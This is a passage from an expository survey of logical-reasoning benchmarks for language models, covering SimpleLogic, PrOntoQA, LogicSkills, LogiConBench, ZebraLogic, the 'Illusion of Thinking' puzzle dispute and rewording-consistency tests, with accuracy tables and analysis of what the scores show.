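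Eight of the 25 patterns involve defeasible reasoning. For example, if blocks A and B are heavy, heavy blocks are normally on the table, and A is an exception, then B is presumably on the table. On the multiple-choice version of these items, GPT-4 scored 69.0% and the students 62.1%, though the students scored 100% on propositional logic. The human sample was small, but the result suggests that calculated answers are much less authoritative when a conclusion is only presumably true.

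### BERT's failure on a second sample

RuleTaker's high scores seemed to show that a model could learn deduction from examples. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested this on SimpleLogic, a very simple family of problems. Each problem has 5 to 30 adjectives, some facts ("Alice is happy"), and rules with one to three conditions. The problems contain no negation, their wording doesn't vary, and their depth is at most six. The model must say whether one more adjective follows.

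BERT can represent the solution. Zhang and colleagues set its parameters by hand so that each layer after the first performs one round of forward chaining, and the resulting model solved every SimpleLogic problem. This did not show whether training would find such a solution.

They sampled problems in two ways. The rule-first method draws facts and rules at random, then calculates which adjectives follow. The label-first method marks each adjective true or false at random, then draws facts and rules that agree with those marks. Either method can produce any problem in the family, but each produces some kinds more often than others. Each dataset had 560,000 problems, divided equally among the seven depths. The table gives BERT's accuracy, in percent, at each depth.

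| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

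The rules of logic are the same in both samples, so a model that had learned to apply them should do well on both. BERT did well only on the kind it had trained on. When trained on both together, it was again nearly perfect on fresh problems from the mixture, but its accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the label-first method.

BERT had apparently learned statistical features of the problems, the simplest being the number of rules. Adding a rule to a SimpleLogic problem can make more conclusions provable but never makes one unprovable, so problems with more rules more often have the answer True. In the rule-first sample, True and False were about equally common among problems with 38 rules, but 92.7% of those with 80 rules were True. A model can therefore guess well by counting rules. The average length of the rules is another clue, because a rule with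 three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one.

The clues in SNLI arose because crowd workers wrote "nobody" and "sleeping" too often, which better instructions might have prevented. Here, the link between the number of rules and the answer follows from logic, so it will appear in almost any sample unless someone deliberately removes it.

Zhang and colleagues tried removing the correlation between the number of rules and the answer. For each number of rules up to 80, they discarded problems until half the answers were True, while keeping the dataset's original size and spread of rule counts. BERT trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on label-first problems at depth 6, up from 57.3%. This is good evidence that rule counting had contributed to the low score, but 68.1% is still poor, so other clues probably remained in the data.

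Removing every feature that helps predict the answer is impractical. Suppose a share *p* of the problems with some feature have the answer True, where *p* is above one half. To balance them without reducing their number, the program must generate about 0.5 / (1 − *p*) times as many problems as it keeps. Among rule-first problems with exactly 15 facts, *p* is 0.908, so the program needs about five and a half times as many. If the average rule length is also within a narrow range, *p* rises to 0.975 and the factor to 20. Fixing the number of rules at 58 as well raises *p* to 0.991 and the factor to about 56. There are a great many such combinations, and some predictive features may be too complicated for a person to think of.

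BERT is a small, old model that had to answer without writing any steps, so its failure doesn't show that today's models fail in the same way. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) repeated the experiment and got the same pattern with BERT, but a proof-writing model called SIP-BART was almost perfect on all three test sets, whichever set it had trained on. BERT's failure casts the most doubt on high scores from models trained and tested on the same generator's output. A model that has never seen a generator's problems can't have learned that generator's particular statistics, although it may still have learned general patterns, such as that more rules make a conclusion more likely.

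### What the written steps show

PrOntoQA's sentences are simple enough for a program to translate a model's chain of thought back into logic and check each step as well as the final True or False. Saparov and He did this in 2022 with GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. They showed each model eight solved examples before each problem, and only the largest InstructGPT model did better than chance.

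On five-step problems with invented categories, 93.2% of the model's steps followed from earlier statements by the one permitted inference rule, and 5.9% were invalid. The model had more trouble choosing which step to take. Suppose it must show that Fae is not herbivorous, and it has just established that Fae is a carnivore. The useful next step is to apply the rule that carnivores are not herbivorous. If the problem also says that carnivores are mammals, then "Fae is a mammal" is equally valid but leads away from the goal. In failed proofs, the first departure from the correct path was far more often a valid but unhelpful step than an invalid one. The model sometimes returned to the correct path, but this became less likely the longer it had been off it.

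This finding is useful for understanding extended argument, because a writer can also make a series of correct points that never reach the conclusion. But PrOntoQA's categories form a single chain with few branches, and its proofs have at most five steps. A long argument offers far more choices at each point. The models are also several generations old, so the result better describes how reasoning can fail than how often it fails now.

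Checking the steps shows whether the written proof is valid, but not whether the model reached its answer that way. In Saparov and He's tests, accuracy did not fall as proofs grew from three steps to five when the categories were real and the rules true. In these cases, the model seemed to skip steps by recalling what it already knew instead of deducing it.

Tafjord and colleagues found a more direct sign of a mismatch. They took the proofs that their model had written in one go and gave it each step as a separate question. On open-world problems at depth 5, after training only to depth 3, 35.1% of the model's proofs were correct, but only 16.4% were both correct and confirmed by its own answers at every step. More than half of the correct proofs therefore contained at least one step that the model did not confirm when tested on it alone. The model that worked one step at a time avoids this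 problem because it uses each written conclusion as input to the next step, though what happens inside the model during a single step is still hidden.

A current reasoning model's chain of thought lies between these two designs. The model can draw on earlier steps as it writes, but nothing forces the final answer to depend on them. The error analysis in *LogiConBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes cases in which models worked out correct intermediate symbols but mistakenly gave those symbols as the final answer. Visible steps are therefore good evidence that a model can produce a line of reasoning, but weaker evidence that this reasoning determined its answer.

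### Formalising, finding counterexamples and judging validity

*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) takes a different approach to the same problem. Logic students learn to judge whether an argument is valid by translating it into symbols and looking for a countermodel, a possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If language models judge validity this way, they should be able to do each step separately.

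LogicSkills has three tasks. In the first, a model translates a sentence such as "All raths are uffish" into a formula. In the second, it receives an invalid argument in symbols and has to construct a countermodel. One such argument is "All F are G; *a* is G; so *a* is F." Two objects are enough for a countermodel if both are G, only the first is F, and *a* is the second. The premises are then true and the conclusion is false. In the third task, the model receives premises and six possible conclusions, and has to identify which must follow. A solver checks the formulas and countermodels by their meaning, so a correct answer in an unusual form still counts.

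Conventional models judged validity well but did badly at countermodels. GPT-4o scored 86.3% on validity and 10.0% on countermodels, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.2% and 13.3%. The reasoning model o3 scored at least 95% on all three tasks, so not all language models have this gap.

The evidence doesn't quite show that the conventional models judged validity without understanding it. People can often see that an argument is invalid by thinking of an everyday counterexample, as with the whales that refuted the duck argument, and might still struggle to specify a formal one. However, the format alone does not explain the failures. Of the faulty countermodels, 72.9% were properly formed but did not refute the argument, usually because they made a premise false.

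World knowledge does not explain the validity scores either. Half of the validity items use nonsense words in the style of Lewis Carroll, and models averaged 84.4% on those and 83.0% on the English ones. Rabern and colleagues leave open whether even the successful reasoning models search for countermodels or get the same results another way.

They also tried teaching the two component skills to a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. Training on 100,000 examples of each raised its translation score from 8.3% to 95.7% and its countermodel score from zero to 22.7%. But its validity score fell from 36.7% to 21.3%, mostly because it often wrote out derivations without choosing an answer. When it did choose, it was about as accurate as before. A larger model, or some practice in combining the skills, might have given a different result.

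### Listing every consistent labelling

LogiConBench tests consistency, meaning whether a set of statements can be labelled true or false in a given way without contradiction. For example, there are eight ways to label the three statements "p or not u", "p", and "s and not p". If p is true, the first statement must be true and the third false, which allows one labelling. If p is false, the first depends only on u and the third only on s, which allows four more. Five of the eight labellings are therefore consistent.

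In the easier task, a model sees one labelling and must decide whether it leads to a contradiction. In the harder task, it must list every consistent labelling, and a single missing or extra entry makes the answer wrong. Chen and colleagues tested 14 models on sets of two to five statements. The leading models generally scored between 85% and 95% on the easier task, and models such as GPT-5 were already above 95% on older consistency benchmarks. On the harder task, the best model got 34% of the lists right.

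That model was GPT-5, and 34% is its average with three worked examples in the prompt. It scored 41% for two statements, 51% for three, 30% for four and 16% for five. Its lists still overlapped substantially with the stored ones, with an average F1 score, which gives partial credit, of about 0.79. Some other models lost marks for formatting. Grok 4 Fast, for example, gave its answer in a usable form at most about half the time.

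The 41% score for two statements is oddly low. Two statements have only four possible labellings, and GPT-5 judged these correctly 93% of the time when given one at a time. If its errors were independent, judging all four in turn would give a perfect list about 75% of the time. Listing every case may be harder than checking cases one by one, which would fit HyperLogic's finding that most mistakes came from missing or extra possibilities.

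Faulty labels may also have lowered the scores. The three-statement example above comes from the version of *LogiConBench* submitted for review, and its stored answer is wrong. The answer includes an impossible labelling, in which "p" is true and "p or not u" is false, and leaves out a possible one, in which only the first statement is true. A model that gave the five correct labellings would get no credit for exact accuracy. If the dataset contains many such errors, 34% understates what GPT-5 could do. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figure does not measure the best current ones.

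The easier task is more relevant to reading a long argument, because a reader needs to notice when the author's claims conflict. The leading models usually detected conflicts among up to five short statements, but a long argument may contain hundreds of claims, many of them only implied.

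## Logic puzzles of increasing size

A puzzle designer can add houses, people or discs without changing the rules. Researchers can then plot a model's accuracy against puzzle size to see where the model starts to fail. Several teams have found that accuracy falls steeply beyond a certain size, but they disagree about what this implies about reasoning.

### Knights, knaves and satisfiability

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are the same kind." There are four possible combinations of knights and knaves to check.

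| A | B | A's statement | B's statement | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False, but A is a knight | True | No |
| Knight | Knave | True | False | Yes |
| Knave | Knight | False | False, but B is a knight | No |
| Knave | Knave | True, but A is a knave | True, but B is a knave | No |

So A is a knight and B is a knave, which can also be shown more quickly. If B is a knight, B's statement is true, so A is a knight too. If B is a knave, B's statement is false, so A is of the other kind, again a knight. Since A tells the truth, B must be a knave.

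With *n* people there are 2^*n* possibilities, or just over a million for 20 people, so shortcuts matter more as the puzzle grows. Even small models can learn to solve many of these puzzles through reinforcement learning. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained a best result of 93.1% this way.

The same puzzle can be written as a formula. Let A stand for "A is a knight" and B for "B is a knight", and let ↔ mean "has the same truth value as". The two statements become A ↔ not-B and B ↔ (A ↔ B). The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula true. Here the only choice that works is A true and B false.

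SATBench, a benchmark from 2025, turns SAT formulas into word puzzles and checks the answers with solvers. Some of the puzzles have no solution, which a model can establish only by ruling out every possibility. According to Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), SATBench exposed failures on hard puzzles of this kind.

### Zebra grids and their search space

The three-house puzzle about Arnold, Eric and Peter shows how a zebra puzzle works. The cook lives immediately to the left of the milk drinker, so the milk drinker can't be in house 1. Eric drinks milk and doesn't live in house 2, so he lives in house 3 and the cook lives in house 2. The photographer isn't in house 1, so Eric must be the photographer. Arnold isn't in house 1 either, so he is the cook in house 2, and he drinks water. That leaves Peter, the gardener, in house 1, and he drinks tea.

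Before we use any clues, the values of each attribute (name, drink or hobby) can be assigned to N houses in N! ways, where N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. With M attributes, there are (N!)^M possible grids, which make up the search space. The three-house puzzle has 216 grids, as counted earlier, and a puzzle with six houses and six attributes has 720^6, or about 1.4 × 10^17.

The formula depends on the houses being numbered. *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (Schrader, Lange and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles without fixed positions, such as matching dogs to walkers and times. One category then serves as the label for the others, so the exponent is M − 1. A puzzle with three categories of four items has (4!)² = 576 possible solutions.

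### Other ways to set the difficulty

The size of the search space is only a rough guide to difficulty. We solved the three-house puzzle in a few steps without guessing, and a much larger grid with very direct clues could be just as easy.

Lin and colleagues therefore use a second measure, the number of conflicts that a solver called Z3 encounters. A conflict is a contradiction that forces the solver to undo an assumption. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by working forward from the clues, while one with many requires trying assumptions and abandoning those that fail.

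*ClassicLogic* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) instead sets difficulty by the strategies a puzzle requires. It covers Sudoku and three related number puzzles. One moderate Sudoku strategy is to find two cells in a row that can each hold only the same two digits, and rule those digits out elsewhere in the row. The generator removes clues much as ZebraLogic's does, but it also requires that a solver limited to strategies of the chosen level can still find the solution.

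Other suites cover many kinds of puzzle. Enigmata pairs programs that generate puzzles with programs that check the answers, so it can be used for both testing and training. BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaces each task in the older BIG-Bench Hard with a harder one that tests similar skills.

### ZebraLogic accuracy by size

ZebraLogic has 40 puzzles for each of 25 grid sizes, from two houses with two attributes to six houses with six. Lin and colleagues divide them into four groups by search space: small (fewer than a thousand possible grids), medium (up to a million), large (up to ten billion) and extra-large. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that each of a selection of the models solved completely.

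| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Extra-large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 | 78.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.8 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 31.7 |

The top two models are reasoning models. They lead the best conventional model by less than 15 percentage points on small puzzles but by about 70 on large ones, a difference that an average over all sizes doesn't show. Making a conventional model bigger helped only on the easier puzzles. Llama 405B solved twice as many medium puzzles as Llama 70B, but the same share of large ones.

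Lin and colleagues also gave conventional models more attempts at each puzzle. With 128 attempts, GPT-4o solved 69.1% of puzzles at least once. The improvement on small puzzles means little, because many have so few possible grids that random guessing would often succeed. A grid with two houses and six attributes has only 64 possibilities, so 128 random guesses would include the right one about 87% of the time. But GPT-4o also solved 49% of the large puzzles at least once, up from 2.5% with a single attempt. Each large puzzle has at least a million possible grids, so guessing can't explain that improvement, and GPT-4o could sometimes deduce the answer, though not reliably.

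In practice, someone has to pick out the correct attempt. Majority voting over 32 attempts raised GPT-4o's overall score only from 31.7% to 38.0%. Asking it to check its own answer raised the score to 33.0%, and asking a second time lowered it to 32.1%. A program that checks each grid against the clues would raise the score much more, but it would also do part of the reasoning that the test is meant to measure.

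Longer reasoning helped more. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged about 5,300 hidden reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) per puzzle, ten times as many as GPT-4o. It wrote roughly 400 tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 Z3 conflicts. Beyond about 30 conflicts, the number of reasoning tokens stopped growing, although the puzzles kept getting harder.

Lin and colleagues call the fall in accuracy a "curse of complexity". They point out that zebra puzzles are NP-complete, which means roughly that a finished grid is easy to check but nobody has found a method that stays fast on all large puzzles. They suggest that the reasoning a model needs may therefore grow exponentially with puzzle size, which may be true but doesn't follow from NP-completeness alone.

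### Present scores and saturation

*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best official ZebraLogic score as of June 2026 was 91.7%. That score came from o3-mini, a model from January 2025, so the leaderboard probably understates what today's best models could do. ZebraLogic is saturated by Deveci and Ataman's 80% threshold.

It is less clear whether SATBench, Enigmata and BIG-Bench Extra Hard are also saturated. In Deveci and Ataman's survey, scores were still below 80% on 25 benchmarks, all but two of them from 2024 or 2025. Deveci and Ataman thought it highly plausible that many of these would pass 80% within one or two years.

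Skaisgiris and colleagues built 400 larger zebra puzzles, called ZebraExtreme, with up to eight houses and ten attributes. The largest have about 10^46 possible grids. Without outside help, the small open models they tested solved at most 1.25% of the puzzles. One model, gpt-oss-20b, used up its allowance of about 30,000 tokens on every puzzle before giving an answer.

The models did much better when they only had to translate the clues and a solver did the search. If the solver found no solution, or more than one, the model was prompted to revise its translation. gpt-oss-20b then solved 84.75% of ZebraExtreme, and Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter model, solved 97.9% of ZebraLogic, including 96.5% of the extra-large puzzles. These models could usually interpret the clues, even in puzzles far too large for them to solve alone.

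The same experiments show that an output limit can be mistaken for a failure of reasoning. On ZebraLogic, where the limit was 4,096 tokens, the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B solved 35.5% of puzzles without a solver, while the ordinary version solved 70.9%. The reasoning version seems more likely to have run out of space, since 4,096 tokens is less than o1-preview's average, although Skaisgiris and colleagues suspect that long reasoning confused it. When it translated clues for the solver in a single pass, the reasoning version also did better on ZebraExtreme (54.5%) than on ZebraLogic (30.2%), even though the ZebraExtreme puzzles are much larger. The output limit for ZebraExtreme was more than seven times as high.

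### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Output limits were also central to the best-known dispute over puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, tested models on four puzzles that require a sequence of moves:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disc at a time. A larger disc may never sit on a smaller one.
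- **Checker Jumping:** swap red and blue checkers along a line with one empty space. With *n* of each colour, this takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. An actor may not be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

The Tower of Hanoi's solution grows fastest. To move *n* discs, you move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the other *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one. The minimum for *n* discs is 2^*n* − 1, which is 31 moves for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

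Shojaee and colleagues at Apple compared reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, with conventional counterparts. On the easiest puzzles, the conventional models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium size. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to around zero, which the researchers called a "complete accuracy collapse".

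Two further results seemed especially damaging. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, though most were well below their token limits. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, where the models failed at about the same sizes as before. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

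### Output limits and impossible crossings

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. At roughly ten tokens per move, a full solution for 13 discs takes about 82,000 tokens, but the main models could write only 64,000. In someone else's replication, a model listed some moves and then wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen argued that automatic marking had wrongly counted such choices as failures of reasoning.

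This objection is right about the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed the results for more than 12 discs. But it doesn't explain the collapse at seven to nine discs, which Lawsen concedes comes well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the models made their first mistake early, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight discs.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 discs, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. Accuracy was very high, although there were few trials. This is good evidence that the models could state the procedure, but weaker evidence that they could work it out, because the program is a textbook exercise they had probably seen many times.

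The objection to River Crossing was more serious. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the Apple team had included these puzzles and marked the models wrong on them. They withdrew those results and kept the ones for up to five pairs. They noted that models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

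Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. With a boat that holds four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across. Everyone stays with their own partner, so no rule is broken, and moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings but almost no planning. No such simple routine works with a boat that holds three.

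Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested whether Gemini would do better on the Tower of Hanoi if it gave shorter answers. They asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, struggling from four discs onwards and often looping through legal moves without making progress. With ten trials per setting, the exact success rates are uncertain, but limits on answer length can't be the whole explanation for the failures.

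### Why a small error rate can look like a collapse

Accuracy can fall steeply without a sudden change in how a model reasons. Suppose a model has the same probability of getting each move of the Tower of Hanoi right, independently of the other moves, and a single wrong move spoils the solution. The table shows how often it would solve the whole puzzle.

| Discs | Moves | 99% accurate per move | 99.9% accurate per move |
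|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% |

The model in the third column seems to collapse between five and eight discs, although its error rate is the same on every move. Cutting that rate to a tenth would let it handle only about three more discs, because each extra disc doubles the length of the solution.

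Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve, which suggests that its error rate per move was not constant. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the assumption of independent errors fits the data poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in a model's attention mechanism, which selects the relevant parts of the text, build up as a task gets longer, and that the model makes a mistake when the total crosses a threshold.

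Their formula has two adjustable numbers: *r*, a rate of noise, and *q*, roughly the number of directions in which an error can pull the answer. When *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. The curve stays almost flat and then drops, with the same two numbers throughout.

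Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including arithmetic, reversing lists and the Tower of Hanoi, with three reasoning models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results closely but failed completely on one task. A good fit doesn't prove that attention is the cause, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. But the results show that a sharp fall in accuracy doesn't have to mean that reasoning has broken down.

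This account also makes sense of the experiment in which the prompt supplied the procedure, since repeating the procedure won't help much if a model already knows it and loses its place while carrying it out. The account is also consistent with another check by Shojaee and colleagues, who removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words and still saw the collapse, because the errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe arise before the model chooses a word.

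Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the tests to nine puzzles, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and satisfiability, and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They again found sharp drops, often of more than 50%. They took these as evidence of shallow pattern matching, which they had predicted would fail abruptly, whereas genuine step-by-step reasoning would decline gradually. But they also point out that a fixed chance of error per step produces a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, so we can't use an abrupt drop to distinguish between the two explanations.

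The evidence still supports the Apple team's narrower claim that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures, even simple ones they could state correctly, and often failed well before running out of space. The drop in how much they wrote also appears to be real, though its cause is uncertain. The results for impossible crossings are not valid, and the collapse in accuracy does not show that the models lack general reasoning ability.

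### The structure of written reasoning

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz et al., 2026) examines how models reach their answers as well as how often they are right. It uses 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty, with five puzzles of each kind at each level. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Model | Trivial | Human easy | Human normal | Human hard |
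|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8% (4,154) | 69.5% (10,180) | 58.1% (17,274) | 5.7% (19,862) |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1% (10,602) | 56.2% (29,714) | 41.0% (43,751) | 1.0% (61,307) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1% (7,695) | 53.3% (20,633) | 44.8% (27,038) | 0.0% (36,787) |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.5% (10,257) | 44.8% (19,033) | 21.0% (23,104) | 0.0% (23,609) |

Each level has 105 puzzles, so GPT-5 solved six of the hardest and Kimi K2 solved one. All four models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared. Writing more did not make a model better than its rivals. On the hardest puzzles, Kimi K2 used about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 but solved fewer.

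To study the reasoning, Berdoz and colleagues turned the three open models' chains of thought into graphs. They demonstrated the method on Tents, a puzzle about placing tents next to trees. Each point in a graph is a claim about the puzzle, and each arrow leads from one claim to another that the model derived from it. Language models extracted the claims and arrows, and a program checked whether the claims were true. The analysis leaves out GPT-5 because OpenAI doesn't publish its chains of thought.

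The researchers then measured how far the reasoning concentrates on a few claims. They start with equal weight on every claim that has no earlier support, let the weight flow along the arrows, and calculate its entropy, H, which is higher when the weight is more spread out. If V is the number of claims in the graph and C is the number needed to state the solution, the efficiency score is

(log V − H) / (log V − log C)

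The score is 0 when the weight is spread evenly over all V claims (H = log V) and 1 when it is spread evenly over just C of them (H = log C).

Efficiency had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). Longer chains of thought tended to contain more checking relative to the reasoning that led to the solution (0.53). Claims were more accurate when a larger share of them supported the solution (0.58). In failed attempts at Tents, the first mistake tended to come earlier than in successful ones, and efficiency was less than half as high.

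These correlations don't show that wandering causes mistakes, because harder puzzles could cause both. The graphs also contain errors. When the researchers checked 200 of the extracted inferences by hand, 75.5% were fully correct, counting any missing premise as an error. Still, the method can distinguish between attempts that would get the same ordinary score. In one example, Qwen3 solved the same Tents puzzle twice, once by a fairly direct route and once after many detours.

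### What a size curve measures

A curve of accuracy against puzzle size mainly shows how far a model can carry out one kind of procedure before an error spoils the result. The gap between o1 and GPT-4o on large zebra puzzles shows that this ability can improve a great deal, but it may not carry over fully, even to similar puzzles. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a system of two linked language models that solved 93.2% of new zebra puzzles from the generator used in its training, but only 64.7% of ZebraLogic, where the format and categories are different. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, which could account for part of the gap.

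The curve also combines skills that an extended argument needs in very different amounts. The solver experiments suggest that small models fail on large zebra puzzles mostly because of the search, since they can usually translate the clues. A reader of a legal brief seldom needs that kind of search, but has to interpret sentences much less clear than "Arnold is not in the first house". Whether a model solves an eight-house puzzle is therefore weak evidence of how well it would read the brief.

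Errors also have different consequences in puzzles and essays. A Tower of Hanoi solution is scored as a failure if it contains one wrong move, whether at move 2 or move 200. An essay may give several independent reasons for its conclusion, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. The damage depends on how much the conclusion relied on that reason, and puzzles with fixed rules and one correct answer don't test whether a model can judge this.

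## Experiments that reword a problem and keep its answer

Making a puzzle bigger changes how much work it takes to solve, but other experiments keep the work the same and change only the presentation. Researchers write a second version of an item, called a matched rewording, that has the same logic and answer but different words, a different order, a different subject or some irrelevant detail. They then compare a model's answers within each pair. A model that works from the logic should answer both versions alike, while one that relies on cue words may not.

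### Why average accuracy can hide changed answers

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 1,800 pairs of problems about who stands in front of whom. It scored 70.0% on the original versions and 72.0% on the reworded ones, but the results for individual pairs suggest that rewording had a larger effect than the small difference in overall scores indicates.

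| | Reworded version right | Reworded version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 54.6% | 15.4% | 70.0% |
| Original wrong | 17.4% | 12.6% | 30.0% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The model got only the original right in 278 pairs and only the reworded version right in 314. It therefore got exactly one version right in about a third of the pairs, but these differences nearly cancelled out in its average scores, which were 70% on the originals and 72% on the reworded versions. With those averages, the model could have solved both versions in anywhere from 42% of pairs, if it never failed both, to 70%, if it solved the reworded version of every original it got right.

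Consistency alone is no better as a measure. A model that always answers yes is perfectly consistent but gets only half the questions right on a balanced test. With eight names, the small model Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer to both versions 75.3% of the time but was right less than 60% of the time, largely because it answered yes so often. Jiang and Zhai disabled four components that carried information about the answer in another small model, Qwen3-8B. Its consistency rose from 81% to 93%, while its accuracy on the original wording fell from 64.5% to 59.0%. The most useful single figure is the share of pairs in which both answers are right.

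### Ordering problems with up to 1,024 names

Each of Jiang and Zhai's problems describes a line of people through comparisons between neighbours, listed in shuffled order. With four people, the comparisons might be "Amy is in front of Bob", "Cal is in front of Dan" and "Bob is in front of Cal", and the question is whether Amy is in front of Dan. The reworded version reverses some of the sentences, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles them all again. The test used 200 pairs of original and reworded problems at each of nine sizes, from 4 to 1,024 names, and half the correct answers were yes.

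The table gives results over all nine sizes, in percent. The models did little or no reasoning before answering. The last column is a control in which the researchers sent the original prompt again, unchanged.

| Model | Original right | Reworded right | Both right | Same answer to both versions | Same answer to a repeated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 89.8 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 96.4 |
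| GPT-5 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 83.6 | 85.7 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4 | 72.9 | 63.2 | 72.1 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9 | 71.4 | 59.9 | 72.5 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0 | 72.0 | 54.6 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 57.3 | 64.8 |

Repeating the same prompt as a control matters because these models' output is partly random. GPT-5-mini changed its answer on about 25% of prompts repeated unchanged and about 33% of reworded ones, so most of its changes may reflect this randomness rather than sensitivity to wording. GPT-4.1 changed its answer on only 3.6% of repeated prompts but 12.1% of reworded ones, so the rewording probably caused most of its changes.

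GPT-4.1 scored at least 94% on the original wording for lines of up to 128 names. With 1,024 names, it scored 77.5% on the original wording and 68.5% on the reworded version. It got both right in only 56.8% of the pairs for which it gave two usable answers, so the 77.5% score alone overstates how often it answers correctly under both wordings.

Shuffling the sentences changed the accuracy of the four GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. Turning every sentence round as well lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's by another 11.2. The choice of words could matter even more. When "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, and it answered yes to 78% of the questions. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 86.2%, so which of the two models ranked higher depended on the pair of words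 used.

### Competence and reliability

Jiang and Zhai call their method competence-based evaluation. The tester picks a rule, generates problems of increasing size that all depend on it, and requires the right answer to every version of every problem. A finite test can show that a model fails this requirement, but can't prove that the model would always meet it.

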